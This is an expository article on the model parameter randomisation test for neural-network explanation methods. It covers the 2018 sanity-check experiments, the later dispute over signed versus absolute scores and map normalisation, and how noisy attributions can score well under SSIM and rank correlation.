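# Repairing the model parameter randomisation test for explanations of neural networks

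## What does the test measure, and why should explanations depend on weights?

The model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) evaluates methods that explain the predictions of neural networks. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and measures how much the explanation of a prediction changes. If the explanation stays much the same, it cannot have shown anything that the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and tried it on methods then in common use for images. The test has since become one of the best-known checks in explainable artificial intelligence.

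The principle that explanations should depend on a model's weights has wide support, but the way the test measures that dependence has drawn criticism. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) collect objections to how the 2018 version scales explanations, the order in which it randomises layers, and how it scores similarity. They propose two modified versions, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT.

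### Classifiers and their explanations

A neural network that classifies images takes the pixel values as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns $C$ scores, one for each class. It consists of layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$, each applied to the output of the one before, so $f(x) = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1(x)$. Inside a layer, units multiply the incoming numbers by weights, add up the products and apply a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the class scores fit a set of labelled examples. The layer closest to the output, $f_L$, is called the top layer.

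An explanation, or attribution map, is an array of scores for how important each input feature is to one prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and researchers call the map a saliency map and display it as a heat map over the image. An explanation method computes the map from a model, an input and a class. Seven methods recur in the literature on the test.

The simplest explanation method takes the gradient of the class score $S$ with respect to the input, $E(x) = \partial S / \partial x$. Each pixel's value in the map is the rate at which the class score would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the pixel's own value, $x \odot \partial S / \partial x$, so a pixel with value zero always gets zero in the map.

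Gradients can miss a feature that has already done its work. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the function climbs to about 0.993, but at $x = 1$ it is almost flat and its gradient is about 0.034. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, for instance an all-black image, to the actual input:

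$$E_{\mathrm{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(z(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1 - t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x .$$

The point $z(t)$ moves from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$, and the factor in front scales the average by the total change in feature $i$. In the example, the method returns the full 0.993. In general, its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

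To reduce visual noise in explanation maps, SmoothGrad adds random noise $g_i$ to each of $N$ copies of the input $x$, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i E(x + g_i)$.

GradCAM produces a coarser map. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which slides small filters across its input and outputs one grid per learned pattern, showing where in the image that pattern occurs. GradCAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, sums the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

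Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) change the backward pass, the computation that runs from the output to the input. Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary route for gradients but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit. LRP distributes the class score itself. In its basic form each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ of the layer below in proportion to what they contributed, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$:

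$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j .$$

Other LRP rules modify this one, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable or by giving extra weight to positive contributions.

All seven procedures use the weights, but the weights may still have little effect on the final map, and a formula alone seldom shows how large that effect is. For example, multiplying by the input leaves some of the image's shape in the map whatever the weights are.

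### The argument for sensitivity

A network trained to recognise birds differs from a random-weight network with the same architecture only in its weights. Everything it learned is therefore in those weights, including any mistake, such as recognising a species by the branch it sits on. A developer who hopes to find that mistake needs explanations that differ between a network that has it and one that does not. An explanation that looks the same after all the weights have changed would hardly change in response to the much smaller difference between a sound network and a faulty one. This is the core of Adebayo and colleagues' argument that a method must be sensitive to a model's parameters to be useful for debugging it.

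The dependence is easiest to see in a linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is the weight vector $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change in the weights changes the explanation. With weights $(3, -1)$ and input $(2, 4)$, the output is 2, the gradient is $(3, -1)$, and gradient times input is $(6, -4)$. Replacing the weights with random values, say $(-0.5, 2)$, changes the gradient to $(-0.5, 2)$ and gradient times input to $(-1, 8)$. Both signs flip, and the second feature becomes more important than the first.

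SmoothGrad gives the same answer as the gradient here, because the gradient of a linear function is the same at every point and averaging leaves it alone. Integrated gradients gives $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ for each feature. (The derivation in the 2018 paper has an extra factor of one half, which cannot be right, since the scores would then add up to only half the difference in output. The dependence on $w$ holds either way.)

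An edge detector, by contrast, is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness using the image alone, so changing a network's weights cannot alter its output. Yet that output can pass for an explanation. Edges trace the outlines of objects, and the object is often what the network has classified, so the picture looks right to somebody who knows the image contains a bird. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and some of the maps closely resembled it. Visual inspection is therefore a poor way to judge whether a map depends on the weights, whereas changing the weights tests this directly.

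"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also makes the argument in a more general form. Every explanation method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't alter its output. A user may reject a method if it is found to have an invariance that conflicts with the task. Invariance to the weights conflicts with debugging a model and with explaining the relation between inputs and outputs that the model has learned. For that relation, a companion test called data randomisation compares explanations from a model trained on the true labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

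The argument depends on the task, so it allows an exception. An architecture is informative even before training. For example, a convolutional network that starts from random weights and trains on a single image can remove noise from that image or fill in missing parts. A map that ignores the weights may therefore still reflect something about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept this and would restrict such a method to tasks for which knowledge of the architecture is enough. It is rarely enough for people who ask why a network classified a particular scan as abnormal.

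### The procedure

In Hedström and colleagues' notation, $\Phi$ is the explanation method, $f$ is the trained model, $x$ is an input and $y$ is a class. One round of the test has four steps.

1. Compute the original explanation $e = \Phi(x, f, y)$.
2. Replace the weights of some layers with random numbers, which gives a model $\hat{f}_l$, where $l$ marks how far the randomisation has reached.
3. Compute the explanation again for the same input and the same class, $\hat{e}_l = \Phi(x, \hat{f}_l, y)$.
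4. Compare the two with a similarity measure $\rho$:

$$q = \rho(e, \hat{e}_l).$$

The class stays fixed in the third step, even though the randomised network may predict a different one. If the class also changed, the explanation could change simply because it was for a different class. A low $q$ means the explanation changed a lot, which is the better result under this test.

The random numbers are new starting values like those a network has before training. Adebayo and colleagues drew them from a truncated normal distribution, and report that a uniform distribution led to the same findings. In Inception v3, they reset the weights, biases and normalisation variables of each block of filters together, which made 17 stages.

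The experimenter also has to choose which layers to randomise. Top-down (or cascading) randomisation starts at the output and works towards the input, and layers already randomised stay random. With three layers, the first round resets $f_3$, the second resets $f_3$ and $f_2$, and the last resets all three. Each round gives a similarity score, and together the scores form a curve. Independent randomisation resets one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. This isolates how much the explanation depends on that layer, whereas later points on the top-down curve also reflect the layers randomised earlier. Full randomisation resets every layer at once and gives a single comparison, at the same state that top-down randomisation reaches in its last round. The cumulative procedure can also run from the input upwards, which Hedström and colleagues prefer because of how signals travel through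 a partly randomised network.

The 2018 paper uses several measures for $\rho$. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The paper computes it on both the signed scores and their absolute values, and the choice between them turned out to matter for some methods. The structural similarity index (SSIM) moves a small window across both maps and compares the means, variances and covariance of matching patches, so it responds to local visual structure that a ranking of all pixels would miss. The histogram-of-gradients (HOG) measure compares outlines and textures. It divides each map into cells, here of 16 by 16 pixels, records the direction and strength of brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the records of the two maps.

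To find what similarity scores chance would produce, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images, each with a map of random noise. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on every measure. Pairs of random maps also scored close to zero, and the largest value was 0.078, on the HOG measure. A similarity of 0.5 after randomisation is therefore far above chance, so some of the original explanation has survived.

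### A yes/no check and a ranking

Researchers draw two kinds of conclusion from these scores. The first is a yes/no answer to whether the explanation responds to the weights. The 2018 paper uses the test this way, reporting that some methods pass and others fail, and it describes sanity checks to run before deploying a method. It also calls itself a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The answer is clear at the extremes but vague in between, because the paper says a sensitive explanation should differ "substantially" and gives no threshold, so users have to choose their own. In an illustrative report on a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey count a cosine similarity below 0.1 as a pass, but they do not offer it as a general threshold.

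The other conclusion drawn from the test is a ranking of explanation methods. Hedström and colleagues say the test assumes that the faster an explanation's similarity falls, the more faithful it is, meaning the better it reflects what the model actually computes. Methods can then be compared by the area under each curve, with the smallest area ranked best. Suppose that one method ends at a similarity of 0.05 and another at 0.25. Both have changed a great deal, and both may well pass on a yes/no reading. A ranking puts the first ahead, which assumes that when two explanations both respond to the weights, the one that changes more is better. The debugging argument does not support this assumption. The assumption also makes the result fragile, because a quirk of scaling or a little noise that moves a score from 0.25 to 0.05 can reverse the ranking without changing the yes/no answer. For this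 reason, much of the later criticism of MPRT is strongest when applied to rankings.

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation, because a method can pass them and still be of no use for the task at hand. For example, a method could ignore the input and return the first $d$ weights of the network as its "explanation". Full randomisation would change every number in that map, so its similarity score would be close to zero, but the map would reveal nothing about why the network classified the image as it did. Requiring sensitivity to the weights rules out the edge detector, but showing that the highlighted pixels are the ones that mattered takes other evidence, for instance from occlusion tests, which hide those pixels and measure how far the prediction falls.

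### Present use

MPRT is still a standard test of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations and sorts the proposals into 41 groups. MPRT has its own group, with five references, compared with 75 for tests that alter the input in the order an explanation suggests. These counts cover papers that introduced a version of a metric, not papers that applied it, so they don't measure how widely each test is used. The review classifies MPRT as a metric of fidelity, its word for faithfulness, and as one that intervenes in the model. It notes that metrics that alter the model help to benchmark explanation methods, but only metrics that leave the model unchanged inform users about the quality of an explanation in actual use. A good MPRT score for integrated gradients is therefore little reason for a radiologist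 to trust a particular heat map.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution maps. One item is the outcome of at least one of the two randomisation tests from 2018. No standards body has adopted the checklist. Their survey also applies the yes/no reading, tabulating thirteen gradient-based and related methods as pass, fail or partial.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) applied the test in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. Their image classifier, the Hindered Transformer, computes each class score as a sum of contributions from separate image patches, so it produces a saliency map as part of its prediction. They checked the maps by following the 2018 procedure from the output layer downwards, measuring similarity with rank correlation and Pearson correlation. Both correlations fell below 0.5 once the final classification layer was randomised,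 then levelled off. This low similarity supports the claim that the maps depend on the learned weights. Jeanneret and colleagues take it to suggest a stronger claim, that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Better evidence for that claim comes from their insertion and deletion experiments, which add or remove image regions in order of saliency and track the probability of the predicted class.

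## What did the original experiments find, and how did signs and scaling affect them?

Besides Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues tested two kinds of smaller network, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which connects every unit to all the units in the layer below. They trained both on MNIST, which has greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and on Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format.

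The convolutional network had two layers of 5-by-5 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs, and it classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The perceptron, with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, reached 98.7%. The convolutional network's random weights had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. SSIM and the HOG measure suit natural photographs, so the experiments used them only on ImageNet and relied on rank correlation for the small images.

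### Passes, failures and a split result

The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially once the upper layers were random. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps changed little, although researchers have since disputed what that failure means. Guided GradCAM also failed. It multiplies the coarse GradCAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, so its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation.

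For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After randomisation, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values, so the methods failed, but it fell to about zero on signed values, so the same maps passed.

The data randomisation test gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on the shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, and the networks did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could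 mistake integrated gradients maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate explanations.

### The workshop paper and the reply

An earlier version of the work, written for a 2018 workshop, drew a harsher conclusion. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. They averaged the correlation over 200 images per data set, drawing the ImageNet images from ten varied classes. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM showed no change on Inception v3. Integrated gradients and the gradient changed at first and then held steady through the middle blocks, though the gradient changed more than any other method as the randomisation neared the input.

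To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues divided the network into lower layers $g$, with weights $\gamma$, and upper layers $f$, with weights $\theta$, so that its output is $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$. They conjectured that explanations mostly reflect $g(x;\gamma)$, and that convolutional layers capture much of an image's structure even with random weights. They cited as support an earlier finding that a simple classifier trained on the features of a random convolutional network misclassifies only 2% of MNIST test digits.

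Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, argued instead that the similarity came from two measurement choices in the workshop paper, which had dropped the signs of the scores and counted pixels that score zero whatever the network does. Their reply covered only integrated gradients, which they had co-invented, and only MNIST.

A negative score from integrated gradients means that a feature counted against the class. Suppose that two pixels score $(0.8, -0.5)$ in the trained network and $(-0.7, 0.6)$ in the random one. The first pixel now opposes the class instead of supporting it, and the second does the reverse. The cosine similarity of the two maps is

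$$\frac{(0.8)(-0.7) + (-0.5)(0.6)}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.5^2}\,\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.6^2}} = \frac{-0.86}{0.870} \approx -0.99 .$$

Taking absolute values first turns the maps into $(0.8, 0.5)$ and $(0.7, 0.6)$, and their similarity becomes $+0.99$, so the test shows almost no change even though the explanation has reversed.

The zeros come from the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ in integrated gradients. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores exactly zero in every network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and rank correlation counts these shared zeros as agreement.

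Ten pixels are enough to show the effect. Let two of them have absolute scores $(0.8, 0.5)$ in one map and $(0.6, 0.7)$ in the other. Their order is reversed, so on these two pixels alone the rank correlation is $-1$. Now add eight black pixels, which score zero in both maps. They tie for the lowest rank, 4.5, and the two original pixels take ranks 9 and 10 in opposite orders. Measured from the average rank of 5.5, each black pixel lies at $-1$ and the other two at 3.5 and 4.5, which gives

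$$r_s = \frac{8(-1)^2 + 2(3.5)(4.5)}{8(-1)^2 + 3.5^2 + 4.5^2} = \frac{39.5}{40.5} \approx 0.98 .$$

Cosine similarity would not have moved, because zeros add nothing to its sums. The same calculation for a large map, in which a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both versions and the other absolute scores have rank correlation $r$ among themselves, gives

$$r_s \approx \frac{3z + (1-z)^2\, r}{1 + z + z^2} .$$

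Two unrelated maps ($r = 0$) thus reach a correlation of 0.86 when half their pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in a simulation, where random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, had a correlation above 0.8 once half the entries were zero in both. Keeping the signs largely removes the problem because the zeros then fall in the middle of each ranking, between the negative and positive scores, where they have little influence on the correlation.

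An experiment to separate the two effects used 50 random MNIST images, randomised a convolutional network from the output down, and compared the integrated gradients in three ways. The last column of the table gives the correlation expected if the two maps share only the image.

| Scores | Pixels compared | Correlation after randomisation | Expected from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | Near 1.0 | 0.99 |
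| Absolute | Only those not black | About 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Signed | All | 0.0 | 0 |

The correlation on non-black pixels dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, and then levelled off at about 0.4. It did not reach zero because the formula still multiplies by the input. Once the gradient is effectively random, each score is a pixel's brightness times a random number, and bright pixels tend to get large absolute scores in any network. Take a white pixel with brightness 1 and a dark grey one with brightness 0.1. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the white pixel has the larger absolute score 94% of the time, so two unrelated networks rank the pair the same way in 88% of cases. With signs kept, they agree in only half. Sundararajan and Taly computed the average correlation between pairs of such maps directly and got 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413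 to 0.437. (The 0.99 in the table follows from putting this value and $z = 0.8$ into the formula above.)

All three measured values match what the image alone would produce. This is good evidence that, on MNIST, integrated gradients keep nothing of the trained network's explanation after randomisation. The chance level of correlation therefore differs between methods. It is close to zero for unrelated noise maps, but for maps multiplied by the same image it can be 0.4, or nearly 1 if the black pixels are included. Ranking methods by absolute correlation thus puts every method that multiplies by the input at a disadvantage from the start.

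*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also traces the failure of integrated gradients on images to this multiplier, which does not depend on the weights. It extends the point to gradient times input, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. The point also applies to some LRP rules, because in a ReLU network without bias terms, the LRP rule with a small stabilising constant gives the same scores as gradient times input. Leaving out the multiplier would remove the problem, but integrated gradients would then lose completeness.

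An image can also leave its outline in a map without any multiplication. The full 2018 paper works this out for a network with one 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of the image, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient takes a different value. New weights change the values in the map, but the changes from one value to another still tend to fall along the image's edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks.

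The full paper responded to the reply by reporting rank correlation both with and without absolute values, which revealed the split result for integrated gradients. It kept the warning about visual inspection, and the reply gives no reason to drop it. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown that explanation methods are trustworthy, only that the workshop results do not show they are untrustworthy. Their argument about zeros is weaker for ImageNet, because few pixels in a photograph exactly match the baseline. The signs and the multiplication by the input are more likely causes there.

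### When absolute values are appropriate

Whether to take absolute values depends on what a method's sign means. The sign of a plain gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score, not whether the pixel is evidence for the class. Suppose that a network recognises a bird by the contrast between its wing and the sky. Brightening a white wing against a dark sky raises the score, so the gradient is positive, while brightening a dark wing against a bright sky lowers the score, so the gradient is negative. The wing matters equally in both pictures. A user who only wants to know where the important pixels are can therefore drop the sign. Taking absolute values changes nothing for methods that have no negative scores, such as GradCAM and the version of the gradient that combines a pixel's three colour channels into the length of a single vector.

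For integrated gradients, gradient times input and most forms of LRP, the sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. In the earlier linear example, the gradient-times-input scores $(6, -4)$ add up to the output of 2, while their absolute values add up to 10, which doesn't correspond to anything the model computed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also favour signed scores. They argue that even a faithful explanation must keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random, and that absolute values make this legitimate similarity look especially large.

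There is still a case for reporting absolute values alongside signed ones. Users of a tool that displays integrated gradients as a heat map of absolute values see only those values, and high similarity between the maps before and after randomisation suggests that much of what they see simply reflects the input image. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and suggest showing positive and negative scores in separate channels. When they did this for a handwritten 8, parts of the digit switched from positive to negative as the network's weights were randomised, and attributions that had covered whole strokes broke into pieces. They add that researchers do not yet understand well how viewers interpret such differences.

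Averaging signed correlations can also mislead. Suppose a method returns the image multiplied by the class score, and the score is positive for every image before randomisation but negative for half of them afterwards. The signed correlation would be $+1$ for half the images and $-1$ for the rest, averaging zero, although every map would still be a scaled copy of its image. The absolute correlation would be 1 for every image, which would expose the method. Showing the spread of signed correlations alongside their mean would too.

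### Scaling the maps

Hedström and colleagues treat absolute values and normalisation as one pre-processing problem. Some normalisation is necessary because methods produce scores on different scales. A difference of 0.1 may be large for a gradient and negligible for LRP. Scale doesn't affect rank correlation, because multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the order of its pixels unchanged. It does affect SSIM and the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared differences between matching pixels.

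A common way to prepare a map for display is to stretch it between its lowest and highest values:

$$e_i' = \frac{e_i - \min(e)}{\max(e) - \min(e)} .$$

The scores $(0, 1, 2, 3, 4)$ become $(0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1)$. If the last score is 40 instead of 4, they become $(0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 1)$, so one pixel shrinks the differences among all the others. The formula also moves the zero point. If one network gives the scores $(-1, 0, 3)$ and another gives $(-3, 0, 1)$, they become $(0, 0.25, 1)$ and $(0, 0.75, 1)$. The middle pixel contributed nothing in either network, but its importance appears to have tripled.

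Dividing by the largest absolute value, the scaling that Binder and colleagues attribute to the 2018 paper, keeps zero in place but still lets one pixel set the scale. The effect on SSIM can go either way. One factor in that index compares the variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ of two matching patches with their covariance $\sigma_{AB}$:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

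where $C_2$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable, commonly 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. Two unrelated patches with variance 0.04 each and covariance 0 score 0.01. If each map has an extreme pixel elsewhere that shrinks all its other scores by a factor of 20, both variances fall to 0.0001 and the unrelated patches score 0.82. If the extreme pixel is in only one of the maps, two patches that were identical before scaling drop from 1 to 0.12.

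Binder and colleagues also have a statistical objection to dividing by the maximum, which varies too much from sample to sample and grows with sample size. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 50,000 is about 4.2. Dividing by the maximum adds variation to the similarity score that is unrelated to the weights. They consider it suitable for displaying maps to people, which requires a bounded range of colours, but not for measuring distances between maps.

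Their remedy is to divide a map $A$ of height $H$ and width $W$ by its root mean square, the square root of its second moment:

$$\tilde{A}_{h,w} = \frac{A_{h,w}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'} A_{h',w'}^2}} .$$

After this step, the average squared distance of the scores from zero is 1 for every map. The step uses distance from zero rather than the more familiar standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean, because zero marks a pixel that made no contribution, while the mean has no particular meaning in an explanation.

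The root mean square depends on every pixel, so it is much steadier than the maximum. In a map of 10,000 pixels where every score has size 1 except for a single score of 20, dividing by the maximum shrinks the ordinary scores by a factor of 20, while dividing by the root mean square shrinks them by 2%. Squaring still gives extreme scores extra weight. If that single score were 100, dividing by the root mean square would shrink the rest by 29%.

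Normalising by the second moment does not settle the question of signs. For two maps scaled this way, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\big(\tilde{A}_{h,w} - \tilde{B}_{h,w}\big)^2 = 2 - 2\cos(A, B),$$

so it carries the same information as cosine similarity. It is 0 for identical maps, 2 for maps with cosine similarity 0, and 4 for exact opposites. The maps $(0.8, -0.5)$ and $(-0.7, 0.6)$ have an error of 3.98 with their signs and 0.02 without them.

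Each of these normalisations also discards the overall size of the scores, which can be informative. For example, Sundararajan and Taly found that the total of the integrated gradients scores approached zero as they randomised the network. But a test that counted this drop as a change in the explanation would be too easy to pass. The method that multiplies the image by the class score would pass as soon as that score shrank, even though its map would still show only the image.

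## Why can a noisy explanation pass the test?

The similarity between two maps falls when new weights change what the explanation shows, but it also falls when the explanation method adds random variation to its maps, whatever the weights. Keeping the signs and choosing a sensible scale do not prevent this, because under common similarity measures, any pair of unrelated maps gets the best test score. Binder and colleagues proved this for SSIM, rank correlation and mean squared error.

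### How SSIM compares two patches

SSIM multiplies two factors for each pair of matching patches $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1 + \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2} .$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average scores in the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance. The covariance is positive when pixels with above-average scores in one patch tend to have above-average scores in the other. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the range of possible values. The similarity between two whole maps is the average of the patch similarities over all window positions.

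The first factor compares the overall level of the patches. It equals 1 when the means are equal and falls as they move apart, to about 0.38 for means of 0.1 and 0.5. The second factor compares their patterns. If both patches have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $r$, the covariance is $r\sigma^2$, and the factor becomes

$$\frac{2r\sigma^2 + C_2}{2\sigma^2 + C_2},$$

which is close to $r$ unless the patches are nearly flat. For two patches with equal means, variances of 0.04 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, a correlation of 0.6 gives $0.0489/0.0809 \approx 0.60$. A correlation of zero gives $0.0009/0.0809 \approx 0.011$.

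### The lowest score belongs to unrelated maps

The first theorem in Binder and colleagues concerns two maps of the same image, for instance one from a trained network and one from a partly randomised copy. It assumes that the expected means of each patch are fixed and that the expected covariance between matching patches is not negative. Among all random processes that meet these conditions, one with zero covariance has the lowest expected absolute SSIM, and that minimum is at most

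$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2} .$$

The proof holds the means and variances fixed, so the first factor of SSIM is constant and only the covariance can vary in the second. The second factor's numerator, $2\sigma_{AB} + C_2$, is smallest at $\sigma_{AB} = 0$, the lowest covariance that the assumption allows. This leaves the absolute value of the first factor multiplied by $C_2/(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)$. The first factor cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, because $(|\mu_A| - |\mu_B|)^2 \ge 0$ implies $2|\mu_A\mu_B| \le \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$. The product is therefore at most $C_2/(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)$, which is the bound and equals 0.011 in the example above.

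Without the assumption about covariance, a completely reversed map would have a signed SSIM near −1, lower than noise. But random weights drawn symmetrically around zero give no general reason to expect reversals. The lowest absolute SSIM would also hardly change. It would be exactly zero at a covariance of $-C_2/2$, which is a correlation of about −0.01 in the example. Binder and colleagues note that noise gets a very small absolute score with or without the assumption.

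The proof uses the expected covariance, but software computes the covariance from the pixels in one small window. In a 5 by 5 pixel window, the correlation between two patches of independent noise varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. These chance correlations largely cancel when SSIM averages over the thousands of windows in a map.

The theorem shows that noise reaches the lowest score, but not that every pair of maps with a low score is noise. In a linear model, for example, new random weights give a gradient map that Adebayo and colleagues describe as white noise. A similarity of zero is correct there because nothing of the old explanation is left. A low score alone therefore cannot show whether the explanation changed because the weights did or because the method is noisy.

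### What the 2018 calibration implies

When Adebayo and colleagues checked what similarity chance alone would produce, they obtained these averages.

| Maps compared | Rank correlation, signed | Rank correlation, absolute | HOG measure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Gaussian noise | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
| Integrated gradients and Gaussian noise | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
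| Gradient times input and Gaussian noise | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |
| Two maps of Gaussian noise | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |
| Two maps of uniform noise | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |

The last two rows show what a useless explanation method would score. Such a method could ignore the network and return a new map of Gaussian noise on every run. The test would then compare two maps of Gaussian noise, so the average SSIM would be about 0.0002, which is close to ideal. The method would rank at or near the top and would also pass the yes/no check, although the network's weights have no influence on its output.

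Running this program twice on the unchanged network would expose it, because the two maps would differ as much as maps made before and after randomisation. The same control would not detect noise in a gradient map, because the gradient calculation is deterministic and always gives the same map for the same network and image, however erratic that map looks.

### Noise in an informative method

Most methods in use fall somewhere between a clean explanation and pure noise. An invented example shows how much a moderate amount of noise can matter. Suppose that a method's underlying explanations for the trained and the randomised network correlate at $r = 0.6$, and that each has variance $s$. The method then adds independent noise with variance $n$ to both maps. Independent noise does not change the expected covariance, which stays at $rs$, but it raises both variances to $s + n$. The correlation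 between the visible maps becomes

$$r' = \frac{rs}{s+n} = \frac{r}{1 + n/s} .$$

With as much noise as signal ($n = s$), the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3. SSIM also halves, from 0.60 to 0.30, because noise raises each variance from the earlier 0.04 to 0.08 while the covariance stays at 0.024. The new weights change the underlying explanation as much as before, but the method now looks twice as good. The correlation would be 0.15 with three times as much noise as signal, and 0.06 with nine times as much.

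This can reverse a ranking. A clean method whose explanations correlate at 0.4 after randomisation ranks below the noisy method above, which scores 0.3, even though the clean method's explanations changed more.

Noise in only one of the maps also lowers the score, though by less. If only the randomised network's map is noisy, again with $n = s$, the correlation falls from 0.6 to $0.6/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$. This case may be common, because randomisation can make a network's output vary more abruptly with its input. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* gives this as the likely reason why integrated gradients responded to randomisation in an experiment with BERT, a language model that Kokhlikyan and colleagues had trained further to classify the sentiment of sentences. They add that the effect depends on how the weights are randomised, and that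 smoothing the network's function reduces gradient noise.

Binder and colleagues warn that tuning explanation methods to score well on MPRT may select noisier ones. For example, SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, and the user chooses how many copies to use. Suppose that the noise variance in a map from one copy is nine times the signal variance, and that averaging over 50 copies divides the noise variance by 50. If the correlation between the signals before and after randomisation is 0.6, the single-copy version scores 0.06 and the 50-copy version scores 0.51. Because lower scores are better on MPRT, a developer who followed the test would choose one copy and lose the smoothing that SmoothGrad was designed to provide.

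### Gradient shattering

Gradient maps are especially likely to contain this kind of noise. In deep ReLU networks, gradients tend to vary across inputs almost like random noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues identified it in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

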